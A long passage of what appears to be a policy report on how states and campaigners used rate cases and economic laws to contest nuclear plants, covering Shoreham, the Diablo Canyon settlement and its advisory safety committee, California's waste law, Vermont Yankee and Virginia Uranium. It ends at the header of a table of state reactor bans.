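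The legislature's law had also exempted LIPA from regulation by the Public Service Commission. Lawmakers expected a public body without shareholders to keep prices low by itself. For LIPA's first 15 years as a utility, customers who had fought over rates got their electricity from a company that the state's rate regulator did not control. Since 2013 a state agency has reviewed LIPA's larger rate increases, but its recommendations are advisory. In September 2026 LIPA's board, which still oversaw a private operator, postponed a briefing on that operator's aggressive debt collection (Harrington, 2026, *LIPA board delays briefing on PSEG LI debt collection*).

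The citizens' board from the racketeering settlement had 13 unpaid members and an executive director, Gordon Raacke, who promoted renewable energy. Its job was to monitor LILCO, which went out of business within a decade. Today's Community Advisory Board is a separate body that LIPA set up in 2017, and LIPA's chief executive appoints its members. The Diablo Canyon settlement in California gave a committee the job of reviewing reactor safety, but neither of these boards had that job.

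One sentence of the 1986 law does count as a safeguard. It still forbids LIPA to build or operate a nuclear plant in its service area, according to the New York State Senate's *Authority not to construct or operate a nuclear powered facility*. It does not apply to private companies or other state agencies, and LIPA has had no reason to test it. New York's current dispute over reactors is again about money, with 36 state legislators opposing Governor Kathy Hochul's plan to support new plants with money from taxpayers and ratepayers (the New York State Senate's *Legislators Oppose Shifting New Nuclear Costs Onto Ratepayers And Taxpayers* (2026)).

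The county's victory also weakened the evacuation argument elsewhere. Its refusal to take part in evacuation planning, along with Massachusetts's refusal at Seabrook, led the NRC to narrow the emergency-planning rule. LILCO regarded that change as the one good result of the dispute.

### Lost trust or a self-inflicted defeat

Aron attributes the closure to a collapse of public trust in the NRC and the nuclear industry. She says LILCO lost its customers' goodwill because its managers would not take public concerns seriously, and that it kept building after the economics of nuclear power and the demand for electricity had changed. This explains why people reacted so strongly to events that had little to do with reactors. In September 1985 Hurricane Gloria left parts of eastern Long Island without power for up to two weeks while LILCO's chief executive stayed on vacation in Italy. Kessel called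 the storm the final "dagger", after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Some protesters give themselves less credit. "I think LILCO lost more than we won," Peter Maniscalco told Bolger and Twarowski. Maniscalco, who camped near the plant for 55 days in 1989, thought the protesters' job was to keep the issue alive until the company ruined itself. LILCO's record partly supports him. The company enlarged the design, kept building as the cost rose, and contaminated the reactor when its license was in doubt.

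But the company's mistakes do not explain why the plant closed. Other utilities made expensive mistakes and still opened their reactors, and the county's refusal added to LILCO's losses, since interest came to about $40 million a month after construction ended. Public distrust was not enough to close the plant either, because the NRC licensed Shoreham despite the opposition. Kessel, who later ran LIPA, thought the protests would have failed without the state's deal. The state could offer that deal because it set LILCO's rates, and because the county had kept the plant idle until the company badly needed a rate increase.

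## Diablo Canyon: a rate settlement that created a safety committee

New York used its power over electricity rates to close Shoreham, and California used the same power over Diablo Canyon, a plant that kept running. Diablo Canyon is on the coast between San Francisco and Los Angeles and belongs to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the private utility that serves northern and central California. In 1988 PG&E settled a dispute over who would pay for the plant and, as part of the deal, accepted a committee of outside experts to review the plant's safety. The deal also changed how PG&E earned money from its reactors, in a way that opponents thought would make them more dangerous.

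### The $4.4 billion dispute

PG&E expected its two reactors to cost about $320 million and the first to open in 1972. They opened in 1985 and 1986 and cost $5.5 billion. The company asked to put the full amount in its rate base. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates, an office within the state utility commission that argues for customers, argued that only $1.1 billion of the spending had been prudent. The state's attorney general supported the advocates.

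Most of the argument was about earthquakes. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 88-12-083* (1988) recounts the history. In 1970 a conservation group, the Scenic Shoreline Preservation Conference, told the AEC that recent earthquakes near the site suggested the plant could face stronger shaking than PG&E had planned for. The AEC reopened its hearings on the second reactor, found the evidence insufficient and granted the construction permit. In October 1972 PG&E learned of the Hosgri Fault, a few miles offshore, and kept building. In 1976, when construction was essentially finished, the NRC ordered the company to check whether the plant could withstand much stronger shaking.

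Then, in 1981, PG&E discovered that its engineers had mixed up the two reactors' mirror-image layouts in part of the earthquake design. The NRC suspended the license, and the company had to reanalyze about 27,000 pipe supports. The ratepayer advocates blamed PG&E's managers for both episodes. PG&E replied that its geologists had followed the accepted science of the 1960s, and that the NRC had made an example of the company to impress Congress.

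The earthquake risk at the site had failed as a reason to refuse a permit, but 18 years later it was worth billions of dollars as evidence of bad management. Although the state could not rule on whether the plant would survive an earthquake, it could ask whether a sensible company would have looked for the fault before building there.

The commission never answered that question. On June 27, 1988, the day hearings were due to start, PG&E, the advocates and the attorney general announced a settlement. The commission thought either side could have won, and approved the deal unanimously that December.

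### Paying for power instead of the plant

Customers normally pay for a power plant whether or not it runs. Under the settlement, they would instead buy Diablo Canyon's electricity for 28 years at a price set in advance. The price would start at 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, rise to about 11.9 cents in 1994, and increase more slowly after that. PG&E had to cover fuel, wages, repairs and any new equipment the NRC required out of this revenue. The company also gave up about $2 billion in charges that had accumulated on its books since the reactors opened.

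Bill Ahern, who ran the ratepayer advocates' office, was delighted to hand over the financial risk. He called nuclear plants "money pits" that "scare me to death financially", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Diablo Canyon Pact Calls for PG&E to Pay Full Cost* (1988), and he was sure Diablo Canyon would be out of service for years at a time. Rates rose by 5.2 percent. PG&E's chairman testified that they would have risen by about 25 percent if the plant's whole cost had entered the rate base.

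Two provisions limited what PG&E could lose. In a bad year it could claim a minimum payment of up to what it would have earned with the plant running at 36 percent of full output. It had to repay this with interest, but only out of half the revenue from output above 60 percent. If it abandoned the plant, it could ask customers for up to $3 billion, a limit that fell by $100 million a year.

The amount of the construction cost that shareholders would actually bear depended on the plant's capacity factor, its output as a percentage of the most it could produce. Witnesses and the commission estimated shareholders' losses at different capacity factors.

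| Average capacity factor over the settlement | Equivalent loss to shareholders |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | nearly $4 billion |
| 55 percent | $2.4 billion |
| 58 percent | $2 billion |
| 62 percent | $1.6 billion |
| 70 percent | about $500 million |
| 73 to 75 percent | none |

The advocates and the attorney general assumed that the plant would run at 58 percent of capacity, the average for large American reactors, so they described the deal as a $2 billion loss for PG&E. No state had disallowed that much for an operating nuclear plant. But Diablo Canyon was already running at about 67 percent, and the commission suspected that PG&E had signed because it expected the plant to exceed 73 percent. Sylvia Siegel, who led the consumer group Toward Utility Rate Normalization (TURN), called the settlement "a sellout".

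Later events supported Siegel's view. In 1994 the ratepayer advocates asked the commission to reopen their settlement, because PG&E was on course to collect more than it would have if regulators had disallowed none of its costs. A second settlement the next year cut the price in steps from 10.5 cents to 9 cents, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 97-05-088* (1997). By 1997 the commission was assuming a capacity factor of 83.6 percent. Customers had paid for protection against poor performance that never occurred. That protection was reasonable in 1988, when the Rancho Seco reactor near Sacramento had averaged a capacity factor of about 40 percent and its customers were paying for it anyway.

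### What one more percentage point was worth

The new pricing rewarded PG&E for every hour that the reactors ran. Together they could produce 2,190 megawatts, and there are 8,760 hours in a year. One percentage point of capacity factor was therefore

2,190 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.01 ≈ 192,000 megawatt-hours,

or 192 million kilowatt-hours. At 7.8 cents each, that came to about $15 million a year. At the 1994 price it was about $23 million.

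This would have mattered most to a manager during shutdowns. Each day with both reactors off cost PG&E about $4 million in revenue, and refueling one reactor ten days faster brought in about $20 million. Under ordinary regulation, the company's income would have been much the same either way. PG&E also kept any money it saved on maintenance, since it could no longer add those costs to customers' bills.

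The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group that had opposed the plant for years, argued that this pricing gave PG&E a reason to neglect work that improved safety but not output. For example, failing to maintain a backup pump that runs only in an accident doesn't reduce the plant's output until the pump is needed. Michael Strumwasser, who defended the settlement for the attorney general, conceded that PG&E would have less incentive to do such work. The Mothers for Peace cited concerns about incentive pricing in NRC memos. They also pointed out that in 1985 the attorney general had wanted any such pricing to come with more NRC inspectors and audits, neither of which the settlement included.

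PG&E's president, George Maneatis, answered that safety and reliability go together because the NRC decides whether a plant may run at all, so cutting corners would be "penny wise and pound foolish". The utilities commission agreed. It thought a company was more likely to "lower its safety guard" under the old system, in which customers paid for a long shutdown. Under the settlement, shareholders would pay for most of it, and the commission said PG&E was in effect "betting the company" on running the plant safely.

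This answer works well for neglect that would soon be noticed. NRC inspectors would probably notice a badly run plant, and a year's shutdown would have cost PG&E about $870 million in revenue at a 58 percent capacity factor, plus repairs. The answer is weaker for small increases in the chance of a rare accident. Suppose a risky shortcut adds one percentage point of output, worth $15 million a year, and the penalty is a one-year shutdown. A company that looked only at revenue would gain from the shortcut unless it raised the yearly chance of a shutdown by more than about 1.7 percentage points. The floor made the shortcut more attractive, since PG&E could have drawn roughly $530 million in the shutdown year and might never have had to repay all of it. Repair bills, lawsuits and a falling share price would make it less attractive, but much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people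 who did not own shares in PG&E.

### A committee that could only advise

The settling parties responded to this worry by creating the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee. Its three members had experience of nuclear power and served three-year terms. The governor, the attorney general and the chair of the California Energy Commission each appointed one, choosing from candidates nominated by the president of the utility commission, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and PG&E. Customers paid for the committee through their bills, initially at $500,000 a year, which was about what the plant earned in three hours at full power.

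The committee could obtain the plant's operating records, inspect the site once a year and make further visits, always with notice. It reported at least once a year. PG&E had 45 days to answer each report in writing, and then the report and the answer went to the governor, the attorney general and the two state commissions. The committee could not order anything itself, but any of these recipients could ask the NRC to make PG&E adopt a recommendation.

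Every group that opposed the settlement also opposed the committee, even if the settlement went ahead. They objected that federal law preempted state regulation of nuclear safety, that the committee had no power to enforce its advice, and that it was a sham to quiet the public. The Mothers for Peace said people would wrongly believe that someone was protecting them, which was "worse than having no Safety Committee". They expected anyone qualified to serve to have ties to the industry, and they noted that citizens' groups had no part in choosing the members. TURN preferred to press Congress and the NRC for more federal inspectors.

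Giving the committee more power would have answered the objection about powerlessness but strengthened the one about preemption. A state committee that could order repairs would have been struck down, as Minnesota's radiation limits were in 1971, so an advisory committee was close to the most that California could lawfully set up. The commission acknowledged that the committee would be "as good or as bad as the dedication of its members", and it was counting on the Mothers for Peace to keep watching the plant as well.

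PG&E accepted the committee while it stood to lose as much as $4.4 billion in the rate case. Strumwasser told the commission that the committee would not exist without the settlement. Arguing about cost therefore secured a safety measure that campaigners had no forum to win on safety grounds alone, although state officials negotiated it without the citizens' groups. PG&E also gave up very little, since it kept a say in the nominations and its customers paid for the committee.

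PG&E's new prices applied from July 1988, but the governor did not appoint the committee's first member until September 1989 and the second until that December. Meanwhile, the Mothers for Peace asked the commission to suspend PG&E's payments until the committee was working. They said the plant was running above 93 percent of capacity and that the NRC had cited three apparent safety violations. They also asked for a formal finding that they had done the committee's job themselves in 1989. The California Public Utilities Commission (1990) turned down both requests, because the settlement had allowed until July 1990 and the committee now had a quorum. The two members were William Kastenberg, an engineering professor who studied reactor accidents, and Warren Owen, an executive vice president of Duke Power, a utility that ran its own reactors.

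### The Mothers for Peace and the Redwood Alliance

California lets citizens' groups recover their costs from a utility if they make a substantial contribution to a rate decision. Two groups that opposed the settlement met the conditions for applying, and the commission treated them very differently. (The Abalone Alliance, which had blockaded the plant in 1981, also applied but had not followed the commission's rules.)

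The Mothers for Peace raised safety arguments in a case about rates. They presented evidence on the pricing incentive and the safety committee, and cross-examined the witnesses for PG&E, the attorney general and the ratepayer advocates. The commission adopted none of their recommendations. It said some would have voided the settlement and called others extraneous, including requests that it put the NRC's views on the record, analyze PG&E's earthquake research and have the committee meet in San Luis Obispo.

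Even so, in *Decision 89-03-063* (1989) the California Public Utilities Commission credited the group with making the settling parties explain on the record how the deal would affect safety. It awarded the Mothers for Peace and their representative, Rochelle Becker, the full $35,228.41 they had asked for, for about 560 hours of work at $50 an hour plus expenses. The committee did hold its public meetings in San Luis Obispo County, three times a year by 1997, but it might have done so without the Mothers' request, since the plant is there.

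The Redwood Alliance, from the far north of the state, argued that Diablo Canyon was uneconomic and that the commission should consider closing it. Its expert, Stephen Bernow, calculated that power under the settlement would cost an average of about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour over the 28 years, compared with about 5 cents from other sources. The alliance also called Robert Kinosian as a witness. He worked for the ratepayer advocates and had estimated that running the plant in 1988 would cost $471 million and that replacing its power would cost $412 million.

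This argument belonged in a rate case, but it failed on the evidence. Bernow described the study as preliminary, and PG&E's own preliminary study reached the opposite conclusion. Kinosian's comparison covered a single year, and the commission thought it treated the cost of dismantling the plant incorrectly. With that corrected, closing the plant would have saved almost nothing.

In March 1989 the commission rejected the Redwood Alliance's entire claim for $65,387.20. The commissioners did not want customers to pay for evidence they had found inadequate, and they thought the rest of the group's work repeated what others had said. One commissioner, John Ohanian, disagreed that the rest was repetitive. The Alliance had noticed that PG&E would now pay for maintenance while customers would still pay for dismantling the plant, so the company could gain by delaying maintenance until it counted as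 dismantling, or by relabeling it that way.

The California Public Utilities Commission changed its position that September. Its *Order Modifying Decision 89-03-063 and Denying Rehearing* (1989) awarded the Redwood Alliance $13,336.89, about a fifth of what the group had claimed, for work on dismantling costs and the floor payments. The Alliance still got nothing for arguing that the plant was uneconomic. To justify paying groups whose recommendations it had not adopted, the commission made an exception to its usual test. The exception covered unusually complex and important cases, especially those in which some parties had settled without the others.

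The two awards are a poor test of which argument works better in a rate case. The Mothers for Peace raised a problem that the settlement had created and that its defenders had to answer. The Redwood Alliance asked regulators to consider giving up a working $5.5 billion plant, and would have needed much stronger evidence than the commission demanded of the Mothers for Peace.

### The committee after the settlement

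The pricing part of the settlement was supposed to last until 2016 but lasted less than nine years. In 1996 the legislature opened California's electricity market to competition, and in May 1997 the utility commission ruled that the settlement no longer had any force under the new law. PG&E proposed to end the safety committee in 2001, arguing that the plant would by then be outside the commission's jurisdiction. The committee asked to continue, and the Energy Commission strongly supported it. The utility commission decided to keep the committee until someone showed that it was no longer useful. It set the committee's budget at $673,077 a year, growing 1.5 percent annually.

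Those proceedings also contain some evidence about whether PG&E took the committee's advice. In February 1997 a supervisor at Diablo Canyon sent the committee a report claiming that PG&E was sacrificing safety for "financial competitiveness". The Mothers for Peace asked the commission to reopen the case and consider the report. PG&E opposed this, saying the committee had already reviewed the supervisor's concerns and recommended improvements to company programs, which PG&E was making. The committee said PG&E had responded positively to its numerous recommendations over the years. The commission refused to reopen the case.

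Both statements were self-interested, because the committee was defending its existence and PG&E wanted to avoid another hearing. As the commission reported them, neither statement named a repair or procedure that the committee had changed. PG&E probably altered some of its programs on the committee's advice, but there is little evidence that the reactors became safer as a result. NRC inspectors and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations were also examining the plant, so any improvement is hard to credit to the committee.

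The committee's value as a place to take complaints is easier to see. The supervisor, operators and other employees went to it, nearby residents wrote to it, and the attorney general's office asked it to respond to alleged safety problems. None of them needed to be a party to a licensing case to be heard.

In 2016 PG&E agreed to close Diablo Canyon when its federal licenses expired in 2024 and 2025. California's 1976 moratorium prevented it from building a replacement reactor. But in 2022 the legislature, worried about power shortages, passed Senate Bill 846 to let the plant run for up to five more years. It also wrote the committee into state law. California's *Public Utilities Code section 712.1* requires the committee to continue until the plant has shut down and PG&E has moved all the spent fuel into dry storage. The committee must also consider the work of a state panel that reviews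 earthquake studies of the plant. Each year it sends its findings to the legislature, the governor, the NRC and others, and PG&E must reply.

Other rules have changed in the direction the Mothers for Peace wanted. PG&E's *Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee Third Restatement Charter and Compensation Letter* (2023) shows that the company no longer helps nominate members. Candidates apply, and the president of the utility commission checks them for conflicts of interest, takes public comment and sends a shortlist to the official making the appointment. The members in 2023 were a retired NRC judge, an industry consultant and a professor of nuclear engineering.

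Extending the plant's life gave the committee more work, and the commission raised members' pay to $270 an hour partly for that reason. The committee's role in the debate over keeping Diablo Canyon open is to assess whether the plant can run safely for longer. The legislature had already voted for the extension when it assigned this work, and only the NRC can refuse to renew a license on safety grounds, so the committee's findings are more likely to affect how the plant runs than whether it stays open. PG&E must respond to the committee's recommendations but still does not have to follow them.

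## California and Vermont: two state laws in court

Federal preemption left the Diablo Canyon committee with only the power to advise. Twelve years before the committee existed, California had passed a law that stopped new reactors by treating nuclear waste as an economic problem, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Vermont's legislators took a similar approach in 2005 and 2006, but a federal appeals court struck down their laws because it concluded that the real purpose was safety.

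### Proposition 15 and the legislature's alternative

Proposition 15, an initiative on California's June 1976 ballot, was openly about safety. It allowed nuclear plants only on two conditions. First, Congress had to lift the $560 million federal limit on the industry's liability for an accident, or the operators had to waive it, so that victims could recover all their losses. Second, the legislature had to find, by a two-thirds vote, that emergency systems had passed comprehensive tests in actual operation and that radioactive waste had no reasonable chance of escaping. The text named the emergency core-cooling system, which the Union of Concerned Scientists had challenged in 1971.

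If the state missed the deadlines, existing reactors would have to cut their output to 60 percent of capacity and later by a further 10 percent a year. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) calculated that the measure could have stopped new construction after June 1979 and closed every reactor in the state by June 1987. Supporters asked why the industry needed a limit on its liability if the chance of an accident was as small as it claimed.

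The initiative lost by 4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had $7 million to spend against the supporters' $1 million, and they argued mainly about cost. This was an easy argument to make because the measure could close working reactors. Pacific Gas and Electric's own analysis, *California's Proposition 15*, lists higher costs and lost jobs among the consequences that the No campaign stressed. State officials also warned in the ballot summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, that electricity prices might rise.

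But the initiative might have lost without any of this. Hensler and Hensler's *Evaluating nuclear power*, a RAND study of the election, found that two-thirds of the public favored continued nuclear development and voted accordingly. It also found that people opposed nuclear power mainly because they thought it risky. The belief most closely tied to their opposition was that radioactive waste would harm future generations.

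On June 2, six days before the vote, the legislature passed three narrower bills. The most important barred new reactors until a state energy commission found that there was a proven, federally approved way to permanently dispose of high-level waste. Another set a similar condition for reprocessing used fuel, and the third ordered a study of building reactors underground. The bills exempted plants that were already built or substantially built, including Diablo Canyon. The two bills that set conditions did not mention reactor safety.

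Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the bills might have persuaded undecided voters that the initiative was premature. The legislature had written the bills as an alternative to Proposition 15, and they would not have taken effect if it had passed. Judging by the Supreme Court's ruling seven years later, the initiative would have replaced a law that survived in court with one that probably would not have.

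### The Supreme Court's reasoning in 1983

PG&E and Southern California Edison sued in 1978 to overturn the waste law. They won in the trial court, lost on appeal, and lost again in April 1983 at the U.S. Supreme Court, where all nine justices agreed on the result.

Justice Byron White's opinion started with the waste. Utilities keep a reactor's used fuel in a pool of water at the plant. The pools were small because their designers had expected the industry to reprocess the fuel, which it had not done. By the time of the opinion, the country had about 8,000 metric tons of used fuel. The waste is a safety problem because it might leak and harm people. It is also an economic problem because a utility whose pool is full may have to shut down its reactor, and that risk makes the plant a poor investment.

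White next found that the Atomic Energy Act left cost and the need for power to the states and did not require them to allow a reactor. California's lawyers also argued that a state could ban new reactors until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns. White rejected this argument because the federal government had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety, so a state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would be invalid. Such a moratorium would also contradict the NRC's judgment that utilities could safely keep building while the government worked on waste disposal, and it would obstruct Congress's aim of making the technology safe enough for widespread use.

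The law therefore needed a purpose other than safety. White found one in a report by the Assembly committee that had proposed the bills. The report called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The law's wording fitted this description because it required only that a federally approved disposal method exist, whereas Proposition 15 would have had California judge whether a method was safe.

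The utilities had some good objections. The law set no limit on what an approved method could cost, and California already had a utility commission that could reject an uneconomic plant. The law had also grown out of Proposition 15, which was plainly about safety. White answered that nobody could estimate the cost of disposal until the government had chosen a method. Because the problem was the same for every plant, the legislature could deal with it once. He also noted that voters had rejected Proposition 15 and that it was not before the Court.

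White also declined to look for the legislators' real motives. Different legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, he wrote, and the search would be pointless because a state could stop any new reactor by refusing it a certificate on economic grounds. He added that Congress could take that power away if states misused it.

The law also did not conflict with the NRC's decision to keep licensing reactors. The agency had decided that building them was safe, not that it was a good investment, and a utility could obey both governments by not building. Congress had recently considered a provision that would have declared requirements like California's satisfied, but the House removed it, partly to avoid affecting this case.

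Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that California's law was valid but disagreed with White that a state could not ban new reactors for safety reasons. In their view, Congress had given the federal government sole control over how reactors are built and run, but not over whether a state should have them. Blackmun noted that the NRC does not compare the dangers of a reactor with the risks and costs of a state's other sources of power. If states could not make that comparison either, no government would. He would have upheld a ban even if the state had acted out of "fear of a core meltdown".

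Both opinions upheld California's law, but their disagreement mattered a great deal to other states, because under White's opinion legislators who wanted to ban reactors needed an economic reason.

### The Vermont Yankee laws

Since 1975, Vermont had required its legislature to approve any new nuclear plant. The legislature did not have to apply any particular standard, and Environmental Law Reporter predicted that the law would survive a preemption challenge because legislators could easily hide their concerns about radiation in a more complex decision.

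Vermont Yankee, the state's only nuclear plant, opened in 1972 with a 40-year federal license. Entergy, a Louisiana company, bought it in 2002. As part of the sale, Entergy promised Vermont's utilities power at favorable prices until 2012 and agreed not to claim that federal law overrode the authority of the Public Service Board, the state's utility regulator. The next year Entergy asked to raise the plant's output by a fifth, which would produce more waste. State law required the legislature to approve new waste storage. The plant had been exempt, but the attorney general's office decided that the exemption had belonged to the former owner, so Entergy had to ask the legislature.

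They responded with Act 74 in June 2005. The act let the Public Service Board approve the storage, but only for waste produced before March 21, 2012, when the federal license expired. After that, the plant could store new waste only if the legislature voted to allow it, and without storage it would have to close. Entergy would pay about $2.5 million a year into a state clean-energy fund. The act also incorporated an agreement in which Entergy accepted requirements on spacing the storage casks, monitoring their radiation and studying flood risk. The flood study went further than the NRC's licensing process.

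In January 2006 Entergy asked the NRC to renew Vermont Yankee's license for another 20 years. A week later, legislators began work on Act 160, which prohibited the plant from running after March 2012 without the legislature's explicit approval. The legislature's stated considerations were the state's need for power, the economics and environmental effects of storing waste, and the choice among energy sources. Before the act, Entergy could appeal to the state's supreme court if the Public Service Board refused it a permit. Under the act, the legislature could close the plant by not acting, and Entergy would have no decision to appeal.

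In January 2010 Entergy disclosed that the plant was leaking tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The NRC concluded that the leak had not harmed the public. The state Senate was considering a bill to let the plant run until 2032, and the bill failed. The NRC renewed the federal license in March 2011, and Entergy sued Vermont the next month.

### "Another word for safety"

Vermont's legislators knew about the 1983 ruling, and tapes of their hearings show them trying to work around it. The appeals court's opinion, FindLaw's *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, gives many examples. When the chair of the Senate Finance Committee learned that the state could not regulate radiological safety, she replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." (The Commons' *State does not have authority to shut down Vermont Yankee* identifies her as Ann Cummings.) While the House was working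 on Act 74, one representative corrected a colleague who had mentioned safety, saying the bill could "only be about economics and aesthetics". Another praised the committee because its findings had been "emasculated and sanitized".

Vermont's lawyers asked the court to accept the laws' stated purposes, as White had accepted California's. In August 2013 a three-judge panel of the Second Circuit Court of Appeals refused. Judge Christopher Droney reasoned that if courts always accepted the official purpose, a legislature could escape federal law by publishing an acceptable reason. He therefore looked at what the legislators had said and at whether the laws would achieve their stated purposes.

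The economic reasons were weak on the second question. In 1970s California, a utility typically owned its power plants and sold to customers who could not switch suppliers. If a reactor had nowhere to put its waste, those customers would pay for the consequences. But Vermont Yankee sold its power on the open wholesale market. If its price rose, Vermont's utilities could buy elsewhere, as they already did for two-thirds of the state's power. The state could also require its utilities to buy renewable energy without closing a reactor, and it had recently let them buy power from another reactor, Seabrook.

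In 2006 Vermont's regulator, the Public Service Board, approved the plant's new waste storage, chiefly for economic reasons. It estimated that Entergy's favorable prices would save Vermonters about $61 million between 2008 and 2012. The estimate did not cover the years after 2012, when the agreement on those prices would end. But legislators who mainly wanted cheaper power would have had a reason to bargain for another discount, and the state did try to get one.

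Droney concluded that Vermont had set out to close the plant out of concern for radiological safety, though he acknowledged that some legislators had other concerns. The court struck down Act 160 and the parts of Act 74 that restricted waste storage after 2012. Droney noted that the 1983 opinion did not make clear whether one genuine economic reason was enough to uphold a law, or whether an important safety reason was enough to strike it down. He thought that, on this record, the Vermont laws would fail under any standard.

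Judge Susan Carney agreed with the result "reluctantly", because the 1983 opinion bound her. She would have distinguished a law about which backup generator a reactor's owner must use from a law about whether the state should have the reactor at all. She warned that judging laws by motive gives states an "irresistible incentive" to hide their concerns about safety.

The ruling left the Public Service Board's review in place. Governor Peter Shumlin, who had voted against the plant as leader of the Senate, hoped that the board would refuse Entergy a new permit. Entergy closed the plant at the end of 2014, citing economic reasons. The Commons reported at the time of the ruling that the company was losing money and planned to lay off hundreds of employees, and that no Vermont utility had a contract to buy the plant's power. The long dispute may have made such a contract harder to reach. But a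 plant that depended on wholesale prices was vulnerable whatever the legislature did, so the closure is weak evidence that the campaign worked.

### Virginia Uranium and the question of motive

The Supreme Court returned to the question in 2019. Virginia Uranium wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, at Coles Hill, Virginia, but the state had banned uranium mining since the early 1980s. Federal regulators control milling, which extracts the uranium from the ore, and the storage of the radioactive waste that milling leaves behind, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had really banned mining because it thought milling and waste storage were dangerous, and the state's lawyers accepted this claim for the purposes of the appeal.

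The ban survived by six votes to three, but no opinion had a majority. The syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) lists three groups of three justices:

| Opinion | Should the Court ask why Virginia banned mining? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, with Thomas and Kavanaugh | No. Preemption generally depends on what a state did, not why | Ban stands |
| Ginsburg, with Sotomayor and Kagan | No, because Congress left mining on private land to the states | Ban stands |
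| Roberts, with Breyer and Alito | Yes. A state may not use a power it has to regulate something reserved for the federal government | Ban falls |

Justice Neil Gorsuch's objections to judging laws by their motives applied well beyond mining. If motives decided such cases, he wrote, legislators might have to testify about their private reasons, and courts might uphold a law in one state while striking down an identical one in another. Legislatures would stop debating openly and "resort to secrecy and subterfuge". Vermont's hearings were a fair example of what he feared, although his opinion was about Virginia. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought this discussion went further than the case required. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the danger of subterfuge was a reason to examine motives. Otherwise, he wrote, any state could get around federal law if it was "not boneheaded enough to express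 its real purpose in the statute". He cited the Vermont decision as a correct use of the 1983 ruling.

A state can therefore ban uranium mining openly because it fears radiation, but it would take a much greater legal risk by banning reactors for that reason. Ginsburg's group thought the Court was right to ask about California's motives in 1983, because the federal government closely regulates reactor construction, and Roberts's group would have extended the inquiry further. Even Gorsuch accepted that a state law on reactor construction risks such an inquiry, although he suggested that the 1983 opinion gave motives more weight than the Atomic Energy Act allows. In SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, the law professor Emily Hammond wrote that the justices' views on legislative purpose were in flux, and she expected more disputes as the Court's membership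 changed. Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court.

### Why one law survived

California's and Vermont's laws were both officially about cost, but only California's survived, so an economic purpose on paper was not enough to protect a law.

| | California, 1976 | Vermont, 2005 and 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors covered | New ones only | One that had run since 1972 |
| What would end the restriction | A federally approved means of waste disposal, once the state had confirmed that it existed | A vote by the legislature, for whatever reasons it chose |
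| Who would pay for a reactor with nowhere to put its waste | Customers who could not change suppliers | Largely the owner, since utilities could buy elsewhere |
| Signs of a safety motive | The law's origin in Proposition 15 and a companion bill on building reactors underground | Remarks on tape and the safety requirements in the storage agreement |
| How the judges treated the stated purpose | They accepted it | They compared it with the hearings and the laws' likely effects |

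California's economic case was more believable than Vermont's. A utility deciding in 1976 whether to build a reactor faced 12 to 14 years of planning and construction and could not know what waste disposal would cost. Vermont's plant already existed, and the state's regulator had quantified its benefits.

The difference between new and operating reactors probably mattered in law as well. White emphasized that California's law did not regulate the construction or operation of a plant, which a state could not do even for economic reasons. A law that closes a running reactor comes closer to regulating operation. But the Vermont judges did not decide the case on this ground, and Carney quoted a report in which the NRC said that state regulators and owners ultimately decide whether a plant with a renewed federal license keeps running. Ballotpedia's *California Nuclear Waste Regulation Initiative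 (2016)* describes a proposal to apply the 1976 conditions to Diablo Canyon, which might have provided a clearer test, but the sponsors did not collect enough signatures.

Courts can strike down a state law even if it applies only to future projects. Utah tried to obstruct a proposed storage site for used nuclear fuel by restricting police, fire and garbage services and by removing the limits on its investors' liability. A federal appeals court struck those measures down in 2004. The Utah case, which Roberts discussed in 2019, suggests that judges become suspicious when a state uses an ordinary power in a way that makes little sense except to block a nuclear project.

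The judges' approach had also changed by 2013. Droney relied on Supreme Court decisions after 1983 that required courts to consider a law's effects as well as its stated purpose. Judges using his method might have given more weight to the link between California's law and Proposition 15. There are too few cases to tell which difference was decisive.

### What campaigners lose by leaving safety out

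The most direct loss was that the law could require less. Proposition 15 had demanded tested emergency systems, full compensation for victims and a judgment by California's own legislature that waste was safe, and the law that passed contained none of these. If the federal government approved a disposal method that Californians considered dangerous, the state could not lawfully keep the moratorium because of that danger. This diluted the safety demand, although voters had just rejected the full version by two to one and it would probably have failed in court. The law still worked as a safeguard, and four decades later it was keeping PG&E from replacing Diablo Canyon with another reactor.

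Campaigners also come to depend on economic facts that can change. When California's law passed, uncertainty about waste made a new reactor look like a bad investment. Reactor opponents in Vermont were still using an economic argument after the wholesale market had made it much weaker. A group mainly worried about a meltdown may end up defending a calculation about electricity prices that it does not much care about, and if the calculation favors the reactor, the group has no lawful argument left at the state level. States could face the same difficulty with AI if Congress reserved AI safety for federal regulators.

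Hiding safety concerns also harms public debate. Proposition 15 put the chance of an accident and the proper limit on liability before six million voters. In Vermont, officials advised legislators on how to avoid mentioning safety, so a resident who wanted to know how dangerous the plant was would have learned less from the hearings than from an honest argument about it. The concealment also failed, because supporters cannot control what every ally says, and one candid remark can become evidence for the other side. Even if nobody mentions safety, the law leaves later legislators no official findings about the danger.

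The judges who struck down Vermont's laws noted that residents could still raise their safety concerns with the NRC, which had just renewed the plant's license for 20 years.

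## State bans on new reactors, 1976 to 2026

California's waste law, which survived in court because its official purpose was economic, was one of 16 state restrictions on new reactors. For decades, few people had reason to attack these laws, because utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s. More recently, the industry and several governors have tried hard to get them repealed, which is a fair test of their durability. By early December 2026, six states had repealed their restrictions, Connecticut had loosened its own, and the other nine were still in force.

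| State | Year | What a new reactor needed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
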